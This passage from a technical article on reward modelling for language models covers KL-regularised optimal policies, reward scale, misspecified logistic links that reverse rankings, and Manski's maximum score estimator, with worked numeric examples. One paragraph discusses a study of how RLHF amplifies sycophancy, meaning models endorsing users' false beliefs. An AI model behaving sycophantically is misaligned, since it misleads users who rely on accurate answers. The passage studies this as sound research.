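The first term does not depend on π. The second is −β times another KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof. The formula is much older. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and notes that control theorists also knew it before language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

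For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₀|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)] · exp((r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀))/β).

A shift b(x) cancels in the reward difference, so it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues also show. Multiplying the reward by a constant does change the policy, just as dividing β by that constant would.

Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, β is 1, and A's reward exceeds C's by 1.4. The next table shows the optimal policy for several values of ρ.

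| Gap ratio ρ | Spread between A and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 2.45 | 1.4 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Very large | 1.4 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2.45 | 2.8 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

With the spread held at 1.4, A's probability stays between 0.57 and 0.67 for every ratio consistent with the three win rates. Doubling the spread raises it to 0.83. In this example, a twofold error in the scale changes this probability more than not knowing the ratio at all. Such an error can easily arise, because Bradley–Terry scores double if the annotators' noise halves.

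One remedy is to standardise the reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) rescaled theirs to have mean 0 and variance 1 over responses from the original language model. This removes any constant factor, so the proportions are enough, and β sets how many standard deviations of reward offset one unit of divergence. They still found that training runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. The formula describes the optimum, and training may stop short of it. When they used a known reward, which let them estimate the optimum directly, their policies were still well below it after two million sampled continuations, though longer training largely closed the gap.

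The spread of the scores also affects the speed of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the initial policy tends to produce, gradient-based training improves the policy slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks those responses.

### Transforming the reward before training

A developer can also change the objective so that it needs only the reward's order. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with its quantile among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. An increasing transformation of the reward leaves these quantiles unchanged, so the trained policy no longer depends on the proportions. But with a uniform reference policy, the quantiles of A, B and C are equally spaced whatever the original gaps, so the new objective has a gap ratio of 1, which the win rates ruled out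 for the reward itself. The average quantile measures the chance of beating a random response from the reference policy, so the new objective is appropriate if the developer wants to maximise that chance rather than the average reward.

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) subtracts a reference value from the Bradley–Terry reward and takes the logarithm of the logistic function of the result. This preserves the reward's order but shrinks further increases in an already high reward. It also helps combine reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Adding raw rewards requires deciding their relative units. The transformed rewards are logarithms of probabilities, so their sum corresponds to the response being good in both respects. That interpretation depends on the logistic link, including its scale.

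### A fixed divergence budget

Instead of penalising divergence with a coefficient β, the developer can set a limit κ and maximise the average reward among policies whose average divergence from the reference is at most κ. Multiplying every reward by 10 then multiplies every policy's average reward by 10 without changing which policies are permitted, so the same policy is optimal and the reward's scale doesn't matter. For a given reward, each binding limit corresponds to some β, so the two formulations produce the same family of policies. They differ when the scale is unknown, because only β has to change with the unit of reward. Ziegler and colleagues sometimes adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence, such as 6 nats for descriptive writing. The developer still has to choose κ, and the acceptable amount of divergence can't be learned from comparisons.

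The ratio ρ still matters under a budget, though perhaps less than expected. Suppose the true ratio is 2.45 and the budget is 0.177 nats, the amount the optimal policy in the table uses at a spread of 1.4. A developer who believes the ratio is 1.1 and uses the same budget gets probabilities of 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13 instead of 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. Measured by the true reward, this policy achieves about 98.5% of the improvement over the reference that is possible within the budget.

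Errors in the reward's unit across prompts can do much more harm, because all prompts share one budget and the optimal policy uses more of it where more reward is at stake. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare a model that corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement of 100 units, with one that improves the responses to two other prompts by 0.2 units each. If labels record only the winner, the second model wins on two prompts out of three. They prove that no algorithm using only such labels can always select the preferred model.

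Suppose each of the three prompts has two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the prompts share a budget that averages 0.111 nats per prompt. The best policy gives the safe medical answer with probability 0.88 and stays near 0.50 on the other prompts. If the developer first divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, the three gaps become equal, and the best policy gives the better response with probability 0.73 on every prompt. Measured by the true rewards, this second policy improves on the reference by about 40% less than the first.

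Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, makes a similar adjustment. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the mean of their rewards and divides by the rewards' standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the division reweights prompts, so the average update generally differs from the gradient of the original objective. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved the quality and diversity of responses in experiments with a Bradley–Terry-style reward. It attributes this to the division amplifying noise when a prompt's rewards are close together. The improvement is therefore not clear evidence that a common unit helps.

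Whitfill and Slocum's theorem does not apply to exact win rates under a common link, because those rates rank reward differences across prompts and so supply the common unit. Whitfill and Slocum object that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair. This is an estimation problem, which a model can reduce by pooling information from many pairs. They also raise the familiar objection that choice frequencies need not measure importance, which is harder to answer.

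Five annotators said how much they would pay for the better response, for more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on ordinary comparisons. Part of that advantage could come from matching the units of the amounts, because squared error also penalises a reward that has the right proportions but the wrong scale.

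### Kallus's Theorem 1: other measures of divergence

The same invariances hold well beyond KL. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence between two distributions p and q is

D_f(p‖q) = Σ_y q(y) f(p(y)/q(y)).

The choice f(u) = u log u gives the KL divergence used so far. Kallus considers the policy that maximises the average true reward r* subject to an average f-divergence of at most κ. His Theorem 1 states that for some β* > 0 and some function λ*(x), this policy is

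π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (f′)⁻¹((r*(x,y) − λ*(x))/β*),

and that it uses the whole budget. The formula comes from setting a derivative to zero. At the optimum, a little extra probability on any response must bring the same net benefit, so r*(x,y) − β* f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals a constant λ*(x) for each prompt. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, derived this relation for a penalty with a fixed β. For KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, and the exponential formula returns.

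The theorem requires f to be smooth and strictly convex, with f′(u) falling to −∞ as u approaches 0. Raising a response's probability from zero then reduces the divergence at an initially unbounded rate, so the optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. The chi-squared divergence, with f(u) = (u − 1)², fails this condition because f′(0) is finite, at −2.

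The budget κ must also be small enough to bind. It binds when the average of ω(x) f(1/ω(x)) exceeds κ, where ω(x) is the reference probability of the best responses to x. For A, B and C under KL with a uniform reference, this means κ < log 3, or about 1.10 nats. With a larger budget the policy can always choose A, so only the identity of the best response matters.

In the formula, λ*(x) absorbs any shift in the reward that depends only on the prompt, and β* absorbs any positive factor common to all prompts. A factor that differed between prompts would change the policy, because β* is the same for every prompt.

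### Kallus's Theorem 2: from reward error to policy error

An estimated reward will not have exactly the right proportions, so the developer also needs to know whether a small error in them can cause a large error in the policy. Let h*(x,y) = f′(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which by Theorem 1 is the true reward divided by β* and shifted for each prompt. Kallus measures the error of an estimated reward h by

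ρ(h) = inf over a > 0 of [ E_x inf over b(x) of Σ_y π_ref(y|x) (a·h(x,y) − b(x) − h*(x,y))² ]^½.

This distance ρ(h), unlike the gap ratio ρ, is the root-mean-square error that remains after the best common rescaling and the best shift for each prompt. Theorem 2 states that if π_h is the policy that h produces under the budget κ, then

‖π_h − π*‖₁ ≤ C · ρ(h),

with one constant C for all the candidate rewards. Kallus's norm weights each response by its reference probability, but his proof also bounds the unweighted sum of absolute differences in probability. For the developer who believes in a ratio of 1.1 when the truth is 2.45, ρ(h) is about 0.12 and the unweighted sum is about 0.08.

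The proof replaces h with its best rescaled and shifted version, which leaves π_h unchanged. It then shows that the policy changes smoothly with the reward when β is fixed, and that the β needed to meet the budget also changes smoothly. This step assumes bounded rewards, bounded curvature of f over the relevant range, a positive lower bound on the probability of every response the reference policy can produce, and a budget that binds for every candidate. The theorem relates how fast an estimator learns the reward to how fast the policy improves, but it gives no numerical value for C and so doesn't guarantee the quality of any particular model.

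### Rewards collected over several steps

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and colleagues study agents that move through a sequence of states and collect reward at each step. One transformation they consider, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole path, the added terms cancel except for the one at the start, so, as they note, the value of every policy shifts by the same amount. If the agent sees a prompt, gives one response and stops, potential shaping reduces to the prompt shift.

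When chance influences the next state, one can also move reward between the possible next states without changing the average for each action. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, such a redistribution and a positive factor. Far more transformations preserve the set of optimal policies, including, in the one-response case, any change that keeps the same best responses. Fewer transformations preserve policies that choose actions with exponential weights at a fixed temperature. Skalse and colleagues prove that multiplying the reward by a constant changes these policies, as it does under a penalty with fixed β.

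Their results also show why noisy comparisons reveal more than perfectly consistent ones. If annotators always chose the path with the higher total reward, every win rate would be 0 or 1 and the data would contain only the order of the paths, which is not enough to find an optimal policy when outcomes are random. With logistic noise, the win rates also depend on the size of the difference in total reward. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

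A reward that is adequate in one environment can fail in another. Suppose an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 for these outcomes have the same average as rewards of 11 and −9, so both give the same optimal policies. If the first outcome's probability rises to 90%, the averages become 1 and 9. An agent's choices in the original environment could not distinguish these rewards, but comparisons between the two outcomes would.

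## What logistic reward fitting recovers when the link is not logistic

Most developers assume that the link is logistic. If it isn't, more data will not correct the mistake. The fit still converges, but to a reward function that can get the ratios between reward differences wrong and even rank options in the wrong order. The error depends on the true link and on which pairs annotators compare.

### The target of a misspecified fit

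Take a single prompt with a finite set of responses. Let q_ij be the share of comparisons that pair response i with response j, and let P_ij be the true probability that annotators prefer i. With unlimited data, logistic maximum likelihood chooses the scores r that minimise

L(r) = −Σ_{i<j} q_ij [P_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + P_ji log σ(r_j − r_i)].

Up to a constant, L(r) is the average KL divergence of the predicted label distributions from the true ones. If the link is logistic, the true reward minimises L(r). Otherwise, the minimiser is the reward whose logistic predictions are closest to the true win rates in this divergence. Econometricians call this reward the pseudo-true value. It exists and is unique up to an additive constant if chains of comparisons connect all the responses and every win rate is strictly between 0 and 1.

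Setting the derivative with respect to r_i to zero gives

Σ_j q_ij P_ij = Σ_j q_ij σ(r_i − r_j).

The left side is how often response i wins, and the right side is how often the fitted model predicts that it wins. So the fit matches the total wins of each response, but not necessarily the win rate of any particular pair. It does match every pair when the compared pairs form no loops, because one can then set each difference r_i − r_j to the log-odds, log(P_ij/(1 − P_ij)), and add these up along the chains. If there is a loop and the link is wrong, the log-odds around it generally don't add up to zero, so the fit can't match every pair in the loop.

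### Annotators who sometimes answer at random

Suppose that annotators follow the link that Christiano and colleagues assumed, F(u) = 0.05 + 0.9σ(u), but a developer fits the plain logistic link. The table shows what the developer infers from a single pair.

| True gap | Win rate | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.545 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.708 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.843 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.934 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 0.950 | 2.94 |

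The logistic fit shrinks small reward gaps by about 10% and large ones by much more. A gap four times as large as another can appear only three times as large. No win rate exceeds 95%, so the fitted gap from a single pair cannot exceed log 19, or about 2.94.

The logistic model assigns almost no probability to a wrong label on a pair with a large fitted gap. Each wrong label lowers the log-likelihood by about 10 nats at a fitted gap of 10, but by about 3 nats at a fitted gap of 2.94. Because 5% of the labels are wrong however large the true gap is, the fit settles at a gap of about 2.94, where the model predicts 5% errors.

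This compression affects the cases where proportions matter most. If the gaps of 100 and 0.2 in Whitfill and Slocum's medical example were in units of logistic noise, the fitted gaps would be 2.94 and 0.18, and their ratio would be about 16 instead of 500.

Always allowing for random answers isn't a safe default either. If the annotators are logistic and the developer assumes 10% random answers, a true reward gap of 2 gives a fitted gap of 2.49. A true gap above 2.94 gives a win rate above 95%, which the assumed link cannot reach, so the fitted gap grows without limit.

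### Balanced comparisons keep the order

The order of the reward survives if annotators compare every pair equally often. The frequencies q_ij then cancel from the condition above. Adding ½ to each side, for an imaginary comparison of i with itself, gives

½ + Σ_{j≠i} P_ij = f(r_i), where f(t) = Σ_j σ(t − r_j).

Because f is increasing and the same for every response, one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has more total wins.

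Ranking items by total wins recovers the true reward order under any increasing link shared by all pairs. If i has a higher true reward than k, then its reward difference against every opponent j is larger, so it has a higher win rate against j. Summing over opponents gives i more wins than k.

Halpern and colleagues describe this as a voting result, in which the logistic fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, meaning their average win rates against the other candidates. They trace the equality of actual and predicted wins to Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. The ranking argument also holds in a finite sample if each pair receives the same number of labels, in which case the fit ranks responses by their observed win totals.

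Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that the argument still holds with unequal frequencies, provided that q_ij = q_i q_j, as when the two competitors are drawn independently from one distribution. The factor q_i cancels, and the same argument applies to weighted average win rates. They study Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after each game in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. They show that these updates are gradient descent steps on the logistic loss, so results about the logistic fit carry over to Elo with unlimited games and shrinking steps.

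Preference data satisfy this condition if the developer draws two responses to each prompt independently from the same policy and doesn't filter the pairs afterwards. The guarantee also assumes that the reward model can give every response its own score. It covers the order of the responses to one prompt, but not proportions.

### A design that reverses the order

Suppose four responses have true rewards A = 10, B = 9, D = 5 and C = 0, and annotators whose choices follow the random-answer link compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. These pairs form no loop, so the logistic fit matches all three win rates exactly.

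- The true gap of 10 between A and C gives a fitted gap of 2.94.
- The true gap of 5 between D and C gives a fitted gap of 2.82.
- The true gap of 4 between B and D gives a fitted gap of 2.65, which puts B at 2.82 + 2.65 = 5.47 above C.

The fit therefore ranks B above A. It predicts that B would beat A about 93% of the time, but the true rate is 29%. The next table compares this fit with the fit to all six pairs in equal proportions.

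| Response | True reward | Fit to all six pairs | Fit to the three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| B | 9 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| D | 5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With all six pairs, the fit recovers the correct order but still gets the proportions wrong. The gap between A and B is 38% of the gap between D and C in the fit, but the true figure is 20%.

The reversal happens because compression shrinks one long comparison more than two shorter ones. Every continuous link F that is not a rescaled logistic function produces a reversal for some set of comparisons. The fitted gap for a single pair with a true gap of u is g(u) = log(F(u)/(1 − F(u))). For such a link, g is not proportional to u, so by Cauchy's equation again there are gaps u and v for which g(u) + g(v) differs from g(u + v). Suppose one response is u + v above C and is compared with C through an intermediate response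 that is v above C, while a second response at almost the same height is compared with C directly. If the second response is slightly better or slightly worse than the first, whichever is the opposite of the fitted order, the fit ranks the two incorrectly.

A design similar to the one in the example arises when annotators always compare a response from one model with a response from another. Suppose the first model answers D 95% of the time and A otherwise, and the second answers C 95% of the time and B otherwise. Annotators now see A against B, but only in one comparison out of 400. The fit puts A about 3.7 above C and B about 5.1 above C, so the order is still wrong.

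Selective pairing is also common where ratings are used. Tang and colleagues found that competitors tend to meet others of similar strength, with a correlation between the two sides' ratings of 0.40 in online chess and 0.37 in Chatbot Arena, where people compare language models. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs of video clips by how much several reward models disagreed about them. Selective pairing can reduce the number of labels needed, but it removes the guarantee that independent sampling provides.

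### The fitted reward depends on the sampling distribution

Even when independent sampling preserves the order of the responses, their distribution affects the size of the fitted reward differences. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) assume that pairs are drawn independently from a policy π and that the reward model can score each response separately. They prove that if the best logistic fit under π gets the win rate of some pair wrong, the best fit has different reward differences under some other policy π′ that can produce exactly the same responses.

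The proof uses the matching of wins. Under π, the fit predicts the correct average win rate for each response y against a random opponent. Suppose it predicts the wrong win rate for y against a particular response y′. Let π′ produce y′ more often, with the probabilities of all other responses scaled down by the same factor. The error on this pair then has more weight in the average, so the old fit no longer predicts the correct average win rate for y. The fit under π′ must predict it correctly, so it is a different reward.

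The effect can be large. In one example, three responses have true rewards 0, 4 and 8, and choices follow the random-answer link. The policy produces the middle response with some probability and the other two equally often.

| Probability of the middle response | Fitted gap between best and worst |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 3.44 |
| One third | 4.32 |
| 80% | 5.12 |
| Near 1 | 5.29 |

When the middle response is rare, the fit relies on direct comparisons between the best and worst responses, where compression limits the fitted gap to 2.94. When it is common, the fit mostly adds up two gaps of 2.65, for a total close to 5.30. If a developer trains a policy on these rewards with a KL penalty and β = 1, the odds of the best response over the worst differ by a factor of about ten between the two extremes, even though the annotators, their link and the true rewards are the same. A developer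 who collects new comparisons from an updated policy should therefore expect the fitted gaps to change even if the annotators' preferences haven't.

Paraphrases have a similar effect. If a policy expresses the middle answer in many slightly different ways, a dataset that treats each version as a separate response gives that answer more weight. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a failure of robustness to clones (near-duplicates). They discuss a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response according to how much of the response space is closer to it than to any other response, so responses in crowded regions count for less. Adding a near-duplicate then barely changes the fitted rewards, if win rates vary smoothly across the space. But the developer has to choose a measure of distance between texts, and the weighted fit still assumes a logistic link, so its error is more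 stable but doesn't go away.

In the three-response example, the wrong link alone causes this dependence, because the preferences are transitive and all follow the same link. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that ratings also depend on who plays whom when the relation "more likely to win against" is not transitive.

Munos and colleagues propose avoiding the problem with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts the win rate directly. With enough flexibility and data, the model learns each pair's win rate separately, so how often other pairs appear in the data doesn't affect the estimate. It doesn't directly give a reward, though, and recovering one from its win rates raises the question of the link again.

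### Linear rewards and the linear conditional mean

When the reward is linear, logistic fitting can recover the relative sizes of reward differences as well as the order of the responses. Let d = φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₀) be the difference in features, and suppose annotators prefer y₁ with probability F(θ*·d), where θ* is the true weight vector. The developer fits σ(b·d) instead. Under a condition on the distribution of d, the fitted b is a positive multiple of θ*, even though the link is wrong.

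In the early 1980s, the statistician David Brillinger proved a result of this kind for least squares with normally distributed regressors, and the econometrician Paul Ruud found sufficient conditions for maximum likelihood in discrete choice models. Li and Duan, in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, extended the idea in 1989 to a wide class of estimators. They require three things:

1. The loss is convex in the fitted index b·d. The logistic loss is.
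2. The expected loss has a proper minimiser, which excludes cases where the weights grow without limit.
3. For every b, the average of b·d among comparisons with the same true index θ*·d is a linear function of that index.

The third requirement is the linear conditional mean condition. To see why it works, we can take any candidate b and group the comparisons by their true index t = θ*·d. The label depends on the features only through t, so the variation of b·d within a group does not help predict it. By Jensen's inequality, replacing b·d with its group average therefore cannot increase a convex loss. The condition makes this average linear in t, and if the order of the two responses is random, the constant term is zero and the average is ct. So the weights cθ* do at least as well as b, and the minimiser lies along θ*. The multiple c is positive when F is increasing, because a small step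 along θ* from zero reduces the loss.

The fit recovers only the direction of θ*. The multiple c depends on the link and on the spread of the true gaps. With the random-answer link, c is close to 0.9 when nearly all gaps are small and falls as more of them become large. Two datasets with different mixtures of easy and hard pairs would therefore give rewards that differ only in scale.

Li and Duan also show that the estimates are asymptotically normal. Under the condition, the error in the direction therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, as it would with a correct link. A developer who could rely on the condition would have little reason to estimate the link, except to learn the win rates.

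Elliptical distributions, such as the multivariate normal, have contours of equal density that are ellipses, and they satisfy the condition for every θ*. There is less reason to expect text features to satisfy it. Many are counts or yes/no properties, such as whether a response cites a source, and their differences take only a few values. Others have nonlinear relationships. For example, a refusal may be short and contain neither factual errors nor useful content, so the features relate to each other quite differently in pairs that include a refusal than in pairs of full answers.

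Violating the condition can reverse the order here too. In this example, each correct fact and each clear example in a response is worth one unit of reward, and each pair in the data differs by either four facts or one example, but not both. With the random-answer link, four facts give a fitted gap of 2.65, or 0.66 per fact, and one example gives 0.89. If a new response has five more facts and four fewer examples than another, it is better by one unit, but the fit scores it 0.23 lower. The condition requires the average difference in facts to be proportional to the true index. That difference is 4 when the index is 4, so it should be 1 when the index is 1, but it is 0.

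*A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression* (Duan and Li, 1991) bounds the bias that such a mistake can cause in least squares, which assumes a straight-line link. Li and Duan's theorem also takes the features as given and assumes that the true reward is linear in them. Training a representation under the wrong link may distort it to fit that link, and the theorem does not cover this case.

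### The order-consistency argument

In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton require only that the reward model rank responses correctly, since they want it to pick out good ones. They call this property order consistency. They assume that annotators identify the better response with probability ξ(Δ), where Δ is the size of the true reward difference and ξ is any increasing function with values between ½ and 1. The logistic and probit links are special cases.

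If annotators do better than chance, the correct order of any pair agrees with the labels more often than the reverse order does. An ordering that agrees with as many labels as possible is therefore correct on every pair that annotators compare, whatever ξ is. Sun, Shen and Ton treat the Bradley–Terry loss as one way to seek such an ordering.

Their formal guarantee is much weaker than this suggests. Suppose the learned ordering agrees with at least 1 − δε of the labels, for some ε below 0.15, and annotators are right with probability at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε on all but a share κ of the pairs. Then the learned ordering is guaranteed to be correct with probability at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ. With the random-answer link, no ordering can agree with more than 95% of the labels, so δε is at least 0.05. Whatever the values of δ and ε, the guaranteed probability is then at most about 11%, which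 is worse than guessing. To guarantee even 50%, the agreement would have to exceed 98.4%. In one of their own examples, with normally distributed rewards and logistic annotators, only 67% to 84% of labels are correct, depending on the annotators' ability and the spread of the rewards.

Fitting by likelihood does not always maximise agreement with the labels either. In the example with two models, the fit puts A and B in the wrong order, but annotators compare them so rarely that this lowers agreement by only 0.1 percentage points. In the design with three pairs, the fit orders every compared pair correctly and reaches the highest possible agreement, but it reverses A and B, which annotators never compare. A developer who checked accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same source would see no sign of the error.

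The same paper proposes training a classifier to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds as the reward. With unlimited data, this score depends only on the response's average win rate. Like the logistic fit, it therefore gives the right order within a prompt when opponents are drawn independently from one distribution. It also ranks the four responses correctly in the three-pair design. But it does not account for opponents' strength. If annotators mostly compared A with B and D with C, the classifier would rate D, which wins 94% of the time, above A, which wins 71%.

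### Counterexamples that drop the common link

Some published examples of failed logistic fits use preferences that no single link could produce, so they can't isolate the effect of using the wrong link.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies language models' tendency to endorse a user's false belief. If the link used for fitting is the true one, the fitted reward gives agreeing responses a higher average reward than correcting ones when the average log-odds of an agreeing response beating a correcting one is positive. The paper constructs four responses for which this average is about 0.32, yet the logistic fit gives the agreeing responses an average reward about 0.07 lower. However, three of the responses form a cycle, in which c beats b 64% of the time, b beats d 98% of the time, and d beats c 94% of the time. A cycle violates even the median restriction,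 so the example has no true reward that the fit could have recovered.

Shapira and colleagues also show that if all the true and fitted win rates lie between δ and 1 − δ, the fitted reward gap is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the predicted win rates. This bound does not assume a common link. With δ = 0.05 and an average error of one percentage point, the fitted gap could be as much as 0.21 below the average log-odds. A clearly positive average log-odds is therefore still informative about the fitted gap when the model predicts win rates well.

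Tang and colleagues give an example with five players whose win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Only four pairs meet, and the fit puts the third player far above the second. This is the same kind of failure as the reversal of A and B, but these win rates violate the quadruple condition. The third player beats the fifth 99% of the time and the second beats the fourth 70% of the time, so under a common link the fourth should beat the fifth more often than the second beats the third. Instead, the fourth beats the fifth 51% of the time, and the second beats the third 60% of the time. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the intervals for the second and third players' scores were 0.72 to 1.17 and 4.18 to 4.68. Such intervals measure sampling error, so they did not show that the order was wrong.

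Without a common link, even balanced comparisons can fail. In the earlier example with a typo, the clean response C beats its misspelt copy T 95% of the time and beats the differently styled S 55% of the time, and T beats S 53% of the time. The true order under the median restriction is C, T, S. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the win totals are 1.50 for C, 0.92 for S and 0.58 for T. The logistic fit therefore ranks S above T, because T loses so heavily to C. (Halpern and colleagues describe a still more basic failure, in which annotators have different rewards and a linear fit ranks a response below one that every annotator considers worse.)

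Halpern and colleagues note that many developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority vote before fitting. The fitted ranking then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many opponents it beats in a majority of comparisons. C has two wins, T one and S none, which matches the true order. The majority vote discards the sizes of the win rates, which contain the information about proportions under a common link. The fitted gaps would grow without limit unless the developer penalised large scores or stopped training early. Finding the majority can also take many labels for a pair as close as T and S.

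## Maximum score: using only which response wins more often

Logistic fitting can put two responses in the wrong order even if annotators favour the better response in every pair they compare. The maximum score estimator, which the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1975, avoids this because it depends only on which response wins more than half the time. It therefore needs only the median restriction.

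### The median restriction

Write Δ = r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₀) for the reward difference, and suppose the annotator prefers y₁ when Δ + ε ≥ 0, where ε is noise. The median restriction says that ε has median zero given the prompt and both responses. If the distribution function of ε is also continuous and strictly increasing around zero, then

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) ≥ ½ exactly when Δ ≥ 0,

and likewise with both inequalities reversed. The spread and shape of the noise can otherwise change from pair to pair, so a 95% win rate over a misspelt copy is no longer a problem.

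Komarova (2026), in *Quantile Restrictions, Revealed Rankings, and the Limits of Multinomial Choice*, asks what behaviour would produce this rule. In the random utility model, exchangeable noise terms for the two responses are enough. Exchangeable means that swapping the terms leaves their joint distribution unchanged, which makes their difference symmetric around zero. The terms can be correlated, as might happen when one annotator reads both responses in the same mood. Exchangeability isn't necessary, because the normal model of Fang and colleagues gives each response its own noise variance and the difference still has median zero.

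Komarova also studies behaviour, such as limited attention, that moves the threshold away from one half. Shuffling the order of the responses cancels a bias towards the first one, but not a bias towards the longer one. Suppose an inattentive annotator picks the longer response 10% of the time. If the other 90% of choices follow the logistic link, a longer response that is worse by 0.2 units still wins slightly more than half its comparisons. Any method that relies on the median restriction would rank this pair incorrectly, however many labels the developer collected.

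When the restriction holds, it identifies only the sign of each reward difference. Even under a common link, a single win rate above one half fits any positive difference. Here the noise can also differ between pairs, so we can choose the difference separately for every pair. Patra, Seijo and Sen (2011), in *A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator*, give the general condition that suitable noise exists only if the index and the win rate minus one half never have opposite signs.

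Two rewards are therefore observationally equivalent when they agree on which response is better in every compared pair. If the comparisons cover enough pairs, they determine the order of the responses to each prompt. This order does not determine whether the improvement from one poem to another is larger than the improvement from one program to another, which a common link would reveal.

### Manski's objective

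Take a linear reward with weights θ, and let dᵢ be the difference in features in comparison i. The maximum score estimator chooses θ to maximise

S(θ) = Σᵢ (2zᵢ − 1) · sign(θ·dᵢ),

where sign(t) is 1 for t ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Each term is 1 if the reward agrees with the label and −1 if it disagrees. With n comparisons,

S(θ) = 2 · (number of agreements) − n,

so maximising the score is the same as maximising pairwise accuracy, the figure that developers commonly report for reward models on held-out comparisons.

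To see why this works with unlimited data, let p(d) be the win rate at feature difference d. The average score is

E[(2p(d) − 1) · sign(θ·d)].

The true weights θ* maximise the expression inside the average for every d, because θ*·d is positive when p(d) is above one half and negative when it is below. For any other θ, the expression is lower by 2|2p(d) − 1| at each d where θ·d has the wrong sign, so an error matters more the further p(d) is from one half.

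This argument holds however often annotators see each pair, so the true weights maximise the average score as long as the selection of pairs doesn't depend on the labels. The logistic fit lacks this property. In the earlier four-response design, annotators compared only A with C, B with D, and D with C, and the logistic fit wrongly ranked B above A. Under maximum score, every reward that ranks A above C, B above D and D above C scores equally well, so the method doesn't determine the order of A and B.

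The disadvantage is that the estimated weights don't show how large a win rate is. As *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model* (2013) explains, the median restriction shows only whether a choice probability is above or below one half. A developer could not use the result to predict whether a better response will win 55% or 95% of its comparisons.

### How signs determine proportions when the reward is linear

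The median restriction gives only the order of an arbitrary reward, but it can identify the proportions of a linear one. Suppose the reward difference between two responses is

v + θw,

where v is the difference in a continuous readability score, w is the difference in the number of correct facts, and θ is the value of a fact in points of readability. Consider pairs in which one response has exactly one more correct fact. If it is also as readable as its rival, it wins more than half the time. As its readability falls relative to the rival's, its win rate falls too, and passes one half at v = −θ. If this happens when it is two points less readable, a fact is worth two points of readability.

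The proportions come from the trade-offs at which annotators are evenly divided, so win rates of 60% and 90% are equally informative about θ. This requires the reward to be linear. Otherwise, we would know how much readability one additional fact is worth, but not whether a second fact is worth as much.

Identification requires three conditions, the first of which is the usual normalisation of the weights. *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa, 2017) fixes one weight at 1, as the readability example does. The developer must therefore know that that weight's feature matters and in which direction.

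Second, the feature differences must not all lie in a proper linear subspace. If every response with one more fact were also exactly 50 words longer, the comparisons could not separate the value of facts from the value of length.

The third condition is that some feature with a nonzero weight varies continuously and widely, whatever the values of the other features. Cattaneo and colleagues require the difference in this feature between the two responses to have a positive density everywhere, given the differences in the other features. In the example, if v only ranged from −1 to 1 and w was never more than one fact, the response with the extra fact would always win more than half the time. We would learn that a fact is worth more than one point of readability, but not how much more.

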